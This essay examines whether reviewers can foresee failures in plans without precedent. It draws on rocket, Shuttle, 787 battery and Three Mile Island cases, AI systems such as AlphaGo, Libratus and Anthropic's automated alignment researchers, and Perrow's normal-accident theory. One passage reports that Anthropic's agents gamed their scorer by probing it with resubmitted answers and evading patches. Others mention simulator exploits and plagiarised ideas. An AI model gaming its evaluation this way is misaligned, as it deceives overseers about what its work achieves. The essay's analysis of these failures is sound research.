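Delta had almost no hidden risk because its engineers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable. This supports Downer's point about design stability. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so the earlier design did not have to be good, as long as engineers learned from its failures.

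The multiples are rough. Nobody had done a detailed risk analysis for most of these rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the understood part of the risk from later flights. Causes other than novelty are also possible, since the Soviet Union developed Soyuz under extreme time pressure. For the reactors, Benjamin and colleagues compared three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years with an American study's prediction of one in 20,000 reactor-years. A reviewer could use such multiples to scale up a calculated risk, but not to work out which fault to look for.

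### The Space Shuttle

NASA launched the first Space Shuttle in 1981. According to collectSPACE, a website for space enthusiasts, managers then put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Formal estimates also varied widely. Benjamin and colleagues cite one from 1982, based on engineering judgement, of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and one from 1983, based more on data, of about 1 in 35. NASA resisted using formal estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

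Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, re-estimated the risk of the early Shuttle flights using thirty years of flight experience and NASA's latest risk model. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. The news report gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's fatal flight in January 1986.

These figures also come from a model, but they can be compared with what happened. If the news report's figures are right, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6, and the chance of one or none was about one in four. NASA lost one Shuttle in those flights, so the hindsight estimate is plausible, perhaps a little high. If the risk was 1 in 35 per flight, the chance of at least one loss was about even. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was 1 in 4,000.

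Much of the Shuttle's technology was mature, and NASA had extensively tested the main new features, such as the heat-resistant tiles. In both fatal accidents, a failure in one part of the vehicle damaged another. On Challenger, hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, in 2003, foam from the external tank punctured the edge of a wing, which let in hot gas when the Shuttle returned to Earth. The combination of parts therefore mattered, and so did the setting, because Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning and the rubber seals in the joint worked badly in the cold.

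NASA knew about both mechanisms beforehand. The *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, and damage to the heat shield on several flights before Columbia's last. Benjamin and colleagues say NASA underestimated the danger because earlier successes had made it overconfident and because it relied on models that nobody had properly checked.

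Successful flights alone did not make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and that it came down in steps, mainly after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix. Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam in the late 1990s, debris strikes increased and the estimated risk to the crew rose by about 80 per cent. This was a small change to a vehicle that had already flown dozens of times, so the size of a change can be a poor guide to its risk.

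### The Boeing 787's battery

The Boeing 787 entered service in 2011 with large lithium-ion batteries, which had rarely been used in airliners. Existing rules did not properly cover them, so the FAA approved them under special conditions, which are requirements written for an unusual feature of one aircraft. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

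In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another gave off smoke in flight over Japan. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the observed rate of such events was at least 200 times Boeing's estimate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. Regulators grounded the aircraft for about three months.

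The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and found that a short circuit had overheated one cell and the heat had spread to the others. Boeing had assumed that a cell with such a short circuit would release smoke without overheating the others or causing a fire. A test in which engineers drove a nail into a cell had supported this assumption, but it did not reproduce what happened in Boston.

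The battery's scale and its use in an airliner were new, but the technology was already common in laptops and phones, and the way it could fail was known. Manufacturers had recalled millions of laptop batteries in 2006 because they could overheat and catch fire, and the FAA's special conditions required a design that prevented a self-sustaining rise in temperature. The reviewers had identified the right hazard but accepted weak evidence that the design controlled it.

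Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents gas out of the aircraft. This protects the aircraft whatever starts the overheating.

The 787 case is well known because the battery failed. The FAA has approved other unusual features under special conditions, and the ones that worked rarely make the news, so this case can't show how often the procedure lets a bad design through.

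### Whether anybody knew

In these cases somebody usually knew of the mechanism before the failure. The pioneer plants were similar. Merrow and colleagues report that once an "unforeseen" problem has appeared, engineers say that everybody knows a certain material "turns into concrete", or that a colleague had found the impurity in 1963. If most surprises are like this, reviewers often lack knowledge that somebody else has, and a wider search would find some of it even for a plan without precedent.

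Hindsight makes a collapse seem easier to foresee than it was. Investigators look for anyone who had seen the mechanism before, and among thousands of engineers they will often find somebody. Merrow and colleagues remark in a footnote that there is almost always someone to say "I told you so". Nobody searches for the warnings about designs that worked.

The Shuttle shows how hard it is to pick out the right warning in advance. Besides the problems with the booster seals, Johnson's list of incidents before Challenger includes two flight computers that failed as a crew prepared to come home, a fuel leak that caught fire during a landing, a hydrogen fire on the launch pad, a brake that locked and burst a tyre, and an engine that shut down on the way to orbit. A reviewer in 1985 could have named the seals as a danger, but would have had to explain why they deserved more attention than the other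 problems.

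## Would superhuman planners produce plans without precedent?

Human engineers designed the bridges, rockets and batteries in those examples, and they usually knew which earlier design they were departing from. A superhuman planner might depart much further. The case for expecting this has three premises:

1. A planner can beat the best human experts only with plans that those experts would not have found.
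2. Plans that the experts would not have found have no precedent.
3. Reviewers cannot see how a plan without precedent would fail.

If all three were true, nobody could properly review a superhuman planner's work. Such a planner is still hypothetical, so the evidence has to come from AI systems that already outperform people at narrower tasks, such as playing a board game, designing physics experiments or solving a mathematics problem.

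### Do planners win only with plans that experts would miss?

The best-known example is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was a "shoulder hit", which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. Go players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake.

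*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Silver's account among 26 stories of AI systems that surprised the people who worked on them. It also cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that people now play better Go after breaking away from some traditional strategies. That is good evidence that the experts had missed something, because their play improved once they had seen it.

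Experts can also know of a precedent for a plan and draw the wrong lesson from it. In 2017 a poker program called Libratus beat top professionals, partly by betting far more than was in the pot. With 100 dollars in the pot, a person might bet between 25 and 100 dollars, while Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, says that many strong players had dismissed such bets because they associated them with bad players, who made them for no reason.

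Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy game Diplomacy, describes a game in which Meta's program Diplodocus, playing as England, abandoned its entire homeland, later took it back and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra has since copied some of the program's habits, but not its most extreme opening. He suspects that the opening would raise his average result, but dislikes the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern, and think that programs trained to maximise their average reward will use up safety margins that human experts keep in case things go badly. A reviewer of an AI planner's work might therefore want to check the safety margins even when nothing else about the plan looks odd.

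But a planner can also beat experts with ordinary methods. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning about what people already know, and knowledge that people don't have. Early chess programs had only computing power, and won by applying human chess knowledge to far more lines of play than a person could examine.

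An AI planner could compare a million ordinary pumping schedules for a city's water against the next day's electricity prices and pick the cheapest, with every main flowing in its usual direction. The utility's engineers would have chosen the same schedule if they had had time to compare them all. The planner would have outperformed the engineers, but reviewers could still use other cities' experience to judge its plan.

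It is hard to say whether the largest recent success of AI in mathematics was without precedent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, which had been an open question for about 90 years. If the proof stands, it is by far the most important that an AI model has produced, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work on the problem for 88 hours.

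Mathematicians were already close to a solution, however. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said everyone expected this problem to be the next of its kind to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic were working on it with AI tools. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI says it began after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two such problems, but denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. People might well have found a proof before long, so much of the AI's advantage may have been speed.

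Superhuman planners would produce plans without precedent in some fields but not in others. This is probably most true where experts have already searched the ordinary plans thoroughly, as Go players had. Few cities have searched their pumping schedules that thoroughly, so a planner there could improve them a lot before it had to try anything strange.

### Do the plans that experts miss have a precedent?

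AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human examples by playing against itself for 40 days. People have spent thousands of years refining joseki, which are set sequences of moves played in the corners of the board. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero found all of the joseki that people played, and only later replaced some of them with its own sequences. Professionals now study those new sequences.

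Something similar seems to be true of AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess. Schut and colleagues cite a 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues, which showed that AlphaZero's neural network encodes human-like chess concepts. That study mostly looked for concepts people already had, so it could not show how many others the network encodes.

Physics has clearer examples, because researchers later worked out where the ideas had come from. In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the lasers, crystals and other equipment in his laboratory. He wanted states of light in which several photons are entangled, meaning they share a single quantum state. He gave the program two crystals, each able to make a pair of photons with three possible joint states, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but a week later it had found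 a state with ten.

Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to see how the program's design worked. The program had arranged the light paths so that nobody could tell which crystal the photons came from, and this uncertainty supplied the extra dimension. Leonard Mandel had used the same technique in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, but Krenn had not known about it, and nobody had connected it with complex entanglement before.

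A later version of the software designed equipment for LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the length of two four-kilometre arms. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the physicist Rana Adhikari found the first designs incomprehensible. His team cleaned them up and still needed months to understand the result. The software had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before leaving the instrument. The design probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had thought of this.

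The Russian idea was not a full precedent for the detector, because nobody had ever tried it in an experiment. A reviewer could use published theory to understand the detector, but would have no record of such rings in use. Mandel's technique was closer to a true precedent, because he had made it work, although in simpler systems.

Krenn's group had a similar surprise with entanglement swapping, a procedure that entangles two particles that have never met. Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed the standard design in the early 1990s. The software produced a simpler one that looked nothing like it, and Krenn was sure it was wrong. It combined the task with ideas from another field, multiphoton interference. A mathematical analysis confirmed the design, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found it worked.

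In all three cases the elements were known and the combination was new, at least to the people who commissioned it. This is partly because Krenn built the software to assemble designs from a fixed set of standard optical components, so it could hardly have invented a new one.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Language models are less restricted because they learn from huge amounts of text. An experiment with Claude, Anthropic's language model, shows how such a system can outdo experts on an open research problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the study, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it published the code and reported the failures too.

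The problem was how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, called "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 64.6 per cent when trained by the weak teacher, it has recovered 0.23 of the gap.

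Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best score was 0.23, on a task in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for code, and a server that scored its results. Each also got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weights of the training examples. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents had reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

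This was a big improvement, but the agents worked far more hours. Assuming eight-hour days, the researchers worked about 110 hours between them, against the agents' 800. The researchers also kept to existing methods, while the agents could try anything. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a weak sense of which ideas are promising. That would count against the premise that beating experts takes ideas they could not have had. But Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail.

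Without different starting points, these agents tended to converge on familiar approaches. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment this way, the agents made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. The team sorted the ideas into eleven families, tracked how evenly the agents spread across them, and found that they soon crowded into a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team also asked Claude in advance for a long list of specific ideas, and that list leaned towards self-training too.

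Their methods worked unevenly on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and describe a method that had scored 0.78. The team tested only this idea on Sonnet 4, and they suspect they applied it poorly. They also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data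 they work with.

Wen and colleagues describe most of the ideas as simple and intuitive, and a few as "alien". Their example of an alien idea is a method for choosing which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. It compares the strong model's internal representations of the training examples, and favours examples whose labels fit those of their neighbours. It also favours examples that lie in crowded regions and about which the teacher was moderately unsure. It then trains on the half that best meets these criteria. Each signal comes from ordinary statistics, so the method is strange in which signals it selects and how it combines them.

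### How new are language models' ideas?

Findings from other research on language models' ideas differ, partly because researchers have measured different things. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents write research papers and build on one another's work. The system's developers read the papers and found that the better discoveries had some novelty but were mainly small changes to existing algorithms.

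Copying can also be hard to notice. In earlier evaluations, experts scored a mixture of human and AI proposals for novelty without any hint that some might be copied. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) instead told experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to hunt for the source. On the study's plagiarism scale, 14 per cent of the documents scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, though they had looked original. The rest may include some good new ideas, but the experts could have missed a source.

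If an AI planner's odd-looking proposal is an old idea in new words, a reviewer who searches thoroughly may find the precedent. The reviewer would have to search by method rather than by name, and perhaps in another field.

Language models' tendency to recombine fashionable ideas seems strong but not fixed. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that models asked for novel research ideas tend to interpolate between concepts that are already popular. The paper also describes a system built to avoid this. One model learns which combinations of ideas make sense, and another estimates which of them existing groups of researchers are likely to think of. The system picks combinations that make sense but that those groups are unlikely to think of. Anyone could apply the same method to engineering plans. It would still combine known ideas, but in ways chosen because few people would think of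 them.

The best evidence that models can be more original than people comes from asking them to invent animals from another planet. People given this task tend to reuse the features of animals on Earth. *AlienBench* (2026) gave it to language models and scored how far their creatures departed from typical Earth animals. People averaged 1.93, and the models ranged from 2.16 to 6.88. But an engineering plan, unlike an imaginary animal, has to work, and that rules out most strange ideas.

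Dharna and colleagues accept that it is still debated whether models can do more than interpolate between their training examples. They argue that systems trained by trial and error with rewards clearly can, because reward favours whatever works, with or without human precedent. Many language models now get some training of this kind. Whether it makes their plans less conventional probably depends on how the trainers check those plans.

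A planner's instructions matter too. In a follow-up study from August 2026, Anthropic used agents that searched the literature before proposing a method. A planner that did the same could give reviewers a list of the nearest precedents, which would make departures from them much easier to see.

### Could reviewers see how such plans fail?

Anthropic warns that AI research could turn into "alien science", with ideas that people find very hard to check. This has not yet happened in Anthropic's own work. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their AI agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect solutions to become harder to check if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to produce ideas that people can follow.

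*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes an important distinction between two kinds of alien idea: those that people were unlikely to have but can understand once they see them, and concepts that people could not form at all. The detector, the poker bets and the Go sequences are all of the first kind. Nobody has produced a clear example of the second, though one would be hard to recognise.

Schut and colleagues tested whether chess experts could learn from a superhuman system, AlphaZero. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of plan. They kept patterns that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI program could learn from examples. They turned these patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each player solved puzzles unaided, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations,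 and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in total | Gain in percentage points | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 42 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 36 | 25 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 36 | 16 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Each was given 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and as many after it, and the gains were about five, three, two and one more correct answers. There was no comparison group that studied something else, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, and some players mentioned its move in their comments but chose another.

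The players called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", but mostly understood the plans once they had seen them. One idea began with an old trick, a bishop move that provokes the opponent into weakening a pawn. The surprise was a queen sacrifice later in the same line, made for a long-term advantage. Again, the novelty was in how the plan combined familiar pieces of knowledge.

This is encouraging evidence that people can understand why a plan works, but seeing how it could fail is different, and the study did not ask the grandmasters to find flaws in AlphaZero's plans. It also used four of the world's best players, who each spent a long time on a few dozen positions. A city's reviewer may have neither that skill nor that much time.

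DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, and the physicists were amazed. But it had used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists recognised the danger and asked the team not to do it again, so the team retrained the network without those coils.

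As with the night schedule and its sediment, the new strategy carried a familiar hazard. An engineer who had known in advance which coils the controller would use could have objected before the experiment. But the controller was a neural network, not a written plan, and the physicists seem to have learned what it would do by watching it. Reviewers can do more with a plan they can read. FunSearch, another DeepMind system, searches for solutions to mathematical problems by writing short programs. When its developers read one, they noticed a symmetry nobody had pointed out to them and used it to find much better solutions.

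Anthropic's agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, which is evidence for the pessimistic view. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher altogether. On code, the agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned correct answers by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting the results and seeing how the score changed. The team had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. They caught these tricks, disqualified the results and added patches, but the agents found new ways around the patches.

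Like design reviewers, those researchers were experts trying to anticipate how a capable system's work could go wrong. They failed to predict the faults but were good at recognising them afterwards. A reviewer of a physical plan may have no chance to recognise a fault until it has caused some harm.

### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians can check a proof that nobody understands. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, and several mathematicians told NPR that they could hardly read it. James Maynard of Oxford said that it was very difficult to extract any understanding from it. Yet few mathematicians doubt that it is correct, because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. This check doesn't depend on precedent or on understanding why the proof works.

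On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as Lean code that he had produced with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he says he does not yet fully understand.

Software like Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. When the newspaper published that article, nobody outside the team had reported checking this for Alpöge's proof. Three days earlier, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* had reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Both may be true if the specialists checked the logic but not the wording of the statement.

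This difficulty would be much worse for reviewers of physical plans. Someone might prove that the night schedule keeps every pump, valve and pipe within its rating and every tank above its minimum level. The proof could be flawless and the water could still come out brown, because nobody had included sediment in the statement being proved. A mathematical problem has an agreed wording, but nobody can write a complete list of the things that must not happen to a city's water.

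### The kinds of novelty that the evidence supports

Of the five kinds of novelty a plan can have, new combinations have the most support, followed by known techniques in a new setting and, more weakly, changes of scale.

| Result | Main kind of novelty | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Setting (a known move in an unusual place) | Playing the game to the end |
| Libratus's bets | Scale | Thousands of hands against professionals |
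| Entanglement-swapping design | Combination | Mathematical analysis, then an experiment |
| Gravitational-wave detector | Combination | Calculation |
| Anthropic's agents' methods | Combination | Automatic scoring |
| Tokamak controller | Setting (coils used for another purpose) | A run on the real machine |

The table contains no new parts or failure mechanisms. This is weak evidence that AI planners won't produce them, because several of these systems could only rearrange what their designers had given them, and people don't learn about new failure mechanisms from games. An AI planner that designs materials or chemicals could well produce new parts. People collected these examples because they were surprising, and no study has counted how many of an AI system's successful plans were conventional. The evidence therefore shows that departures from precedent happen, but not how often.

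How quickly and safely people can test a plan probably affects how far a planner can depart from precedent. AlphaGo Zero could play an enormous number of games against itself in 40 days, and a bad idea lost it only one game. Anthropic's agents could submit unlimited results for scoring. But the night schedule can run only once a night in one city, where a bad idea could make people ill. Without quick, safe trials, a planner would have to find unprecedented plans by reasoning alone or in a simulator.

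A planner that uses a simulator searches for whatever scores well in it, which can include plans that exploit the simulator's errors. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in a virtual world that used a bug in its physics to "surf" on boxes. A planner that relied on a water model without sediment would recommend reversing mains too often. Unusual plans are more likely than ordinary ones to depend on an error in the model, because people have tried the ordinary ones on real networks and corrected the model where it was wrong. An unusual plan with an excellent score therefore needs a trial on real pipes.

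Some of the premises hold up better than others. Experts do miss good plans, but planners can also win without using the plans experts miss. Most of the surprising plans examined so far rest partly on something already known, although often in a distant field and sometimes only in theory. Reviewers have usually understood such plans with effort, but they have been much less successful at predicting the plans' faults. This evidence suggests that the most likely difficult case is a new combination like the night schedule.

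## Interaction failures and the normal accident argument

New combinations like the night schedule fail through interactions. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that no review can catch all such failures. He developed it after writing a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called that accident "normal", meaning that such accidents follow from the way some systems are built, so they will happen now and then however well people run those systems.

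### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's argument rests on two properties of a system, one of which is interactive complexity. In *Normal accidents* (1999), a system has this property if its parts can affect one another in unfamiliar or unexpected sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, a stopped machine holds up the next one and everybody can see why. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists some sources of complexity, such as parts so close together that trouble in one reaches another, or several parts that depend on one shared item, which Perrow calls a common-mode connection.

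A system is tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly spreads to others and there is little slack to absorb it. The American health agency AHRQ describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain time once started. It considers many health care organisations complex but only hospitals tightly coupled.

Engineers can choose how tightly a system is coupled. Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* compares reactors from different manufacturers. Steam generators in the Three Mile Island design could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply. Those in two rival designs took 15 or 30 minutes, which gave operators much longer to find the fault.

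### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two water circuits. High-pressure water in the first carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it turned water in the second circuit into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, cushioned pressure changes in the first circuit. The accident on 28 March 1979 went roughly as follows.

1. A faulty valve probably let water into the equipment that purified the second circuit, and the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped.
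2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through.
3. Pressure rose in the first circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed the valve as closed, because it reported only the signal sent to the valve.
4. Emergency pumps began to inject water. The operators saw the pressuriser filling up and feared that it would fill completely, which can damage the system, so they cut the injection to about half.
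5. Cooling water went on escaping through the stuck valve, and the core overheated. No instrument measured the water level in the core.

About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped. During the accident, so many alarms sounded that the operators turned some off, and the computer's printout fell up to an hour and a half behind. One supervisor said they knew something unusual was happening, but based each decision on something they understood.

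Much of this had happened before. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. In September 1977 one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut the injection. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out on paper how a leak could mislead operators in this way. His analysis reached the nuclear regulator in November 1977 and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, the following April. Two months before the accident, the manufacturer replied that it had already considered these matters.

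Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that two of the manufacturer's technical staff had also identified the misleading pressuriser reading. Their memo asking the company to warn its customers was passed between offices for well over a year. Perrow replies that everyone treated these warnings like hundreds of others. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and in his view only hindsight shows which of them were warnings. He adds that new instructions to keep injecting water, issued to operators after the accident, proved dangerous at another plant within months.

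### From unlisted interactions to inevitable accidents

Perrow's argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Parts, designs and operators are never perfect, so small failures keep happening.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in far more ways than anybody can list or train for.
3. Some combinations will therefore take operators by surprise. They will mistake what is happening for something familiar and may make it worse.
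4. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble will spread before they understand it.
5. More safety devices do not solve the problem, because each one adds parts and further interactions.

Charles Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that people should look for alternatives to these systems when an accident could be catastrophic.

An "inevitable" accident can still be very rare, because any accident rate above zero makes an accident nearly certain if people run the system for long enough. If the rate were one in 10,000 per reactor each year, 400 reactors would have an accident about every 25 years. If it were one in a million, they would have one about every 2,500 years. Accidents are inevitable in both cases, but few governments would consider the two rates equally bad. A reviewer needs to know the rate, which the normal accident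 argument does not include.

The fifth step is also open to challenge. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that backup equipment adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks. NASA's managers launched Challenger partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. However, Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective ways to make a system safer. An engineer can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary links, or use connectors that fit only the right socket. Changes like these can reduce the number of interactions in a system.

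### Counting the combinations

Arithmetic supports the second step. At one minute per combination, a reviewer would need n(n − 1)/2 minutes to check every possible pair in a system of n elements and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 minutes to check every possible triple.

| Elements that interact | Combinations among 100 elements | Time for one reviewer, working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 2 weeks |
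| 3 | 161,700 | 67 weeks |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 31 years |

Three events can happen in six orders, so the triples become 970,200 sequences. Varying the time between events adds more cases for the reviewer to consider.

These numbers overstate the work, because most pairs of elements don't affect each other. If each of the 100 elements affected only four others, there would be 200 linked pairs and at most 600 linked triples, and a reviewer could check them all in about two days. Perrow would answer that real systems have links that are missing from the drawings. For example, a pipe can leak onto an electrical cabinet beneath it, although no diagram connects them. The difficulty of a review therefore depends less on the size of the system than on the number of links missing from its drawings.

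### How few conditions most software failures need

Software testers have the same problem with combinations. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to be true at once for a program to fail. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

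One study analysed 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing and compared them with earlier studies of other software. A single condition was enough to trigger most of the NASA failures. Testing every pair of settings would have found 97 per cent of the faults in recalled medical devices, and the most complex of those faults needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70 per cent of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

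This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A program with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, too many to test. It has 48,450,000 combinations of four settings, and each test run covers 4,845 of them because it sets all 20 inputs at once. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen runs would cover every combination of four settings, and one tool can cover every pair in 180 runs.

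Later work supports this. *Our Research Program* by Kuhn reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, reports that in several studies, testing four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It also warns that such tests may miss defects.

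This is good news for plan reviewers because it suggests that many interaction failures need only a few things to coincide. In software, large combinations seem to matter very little, although Perrow's counting makes every combination look equally worrying.

But testers can count combinations only of the inputs they have listed. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 because its software, taken from Ariane 4, could not handle a horizontal speed higher than the older rocket had reached. That single condition would have been easy to test for anyone who had thought of it. Reviewers also cannot run a plan 20,000 times. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may work less well where the order of events matters, as it does in most plans.

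One study they cite examined Remote Agent, an early AI planner that NASA let plan and control a spacecraft's operations without human help in 1999. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of two kinds of planning fault, but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interfaces. These were faults in the planner itself, so the results don't show how often its plans would have failed. The medical figures are incomplete too, because only 109 of the 342 recall records had enough detail to count the conditions, and the most puzzling failures may be among the rest.

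Even a failure that needs few conditions can be hard to find in advance. The accident at Three Mile Island needed perhaps four or five: the loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve, the misleading light and the operators' fear of a full pressuriser. The plant had between one and two thousand valves, and a thousand elements have about 41 billion possible combinations of four.

### Organisations that rarely fail

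Perrow's theory prompted researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to study organisations that seemed to contradict it. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others observed air traffic control, aircraft carriers and similar operations that did dangerous work for years with very few accidents, and called them high reliability organisations. People there look for small failures, keep backups, train constantly and let whoever is closest to a problem act on it. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

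Perrow replied that these practices do not affect the accidents his theory is about, because those come from the system's structure, whoever is running it. Leveson and colleagues argue instead that most of the organisations were never tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft well apart, so that somebody can correct a mistake before it matters. This weakens both the Berkeley researchers' case against Perrow and Perrow's own case, because it means that designers can loosen a system he would class as tightly coupled.

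For a reviewer of unprecedented plans, the conditions behind these good records matter most. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in high reliability organisations have nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their work, and that their processes are relatively stable. Neither condition holds for a plan that nobody has carried out. The organisations they studied could also easily put safety first. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather, whereas a water utility has to deliver water every day.

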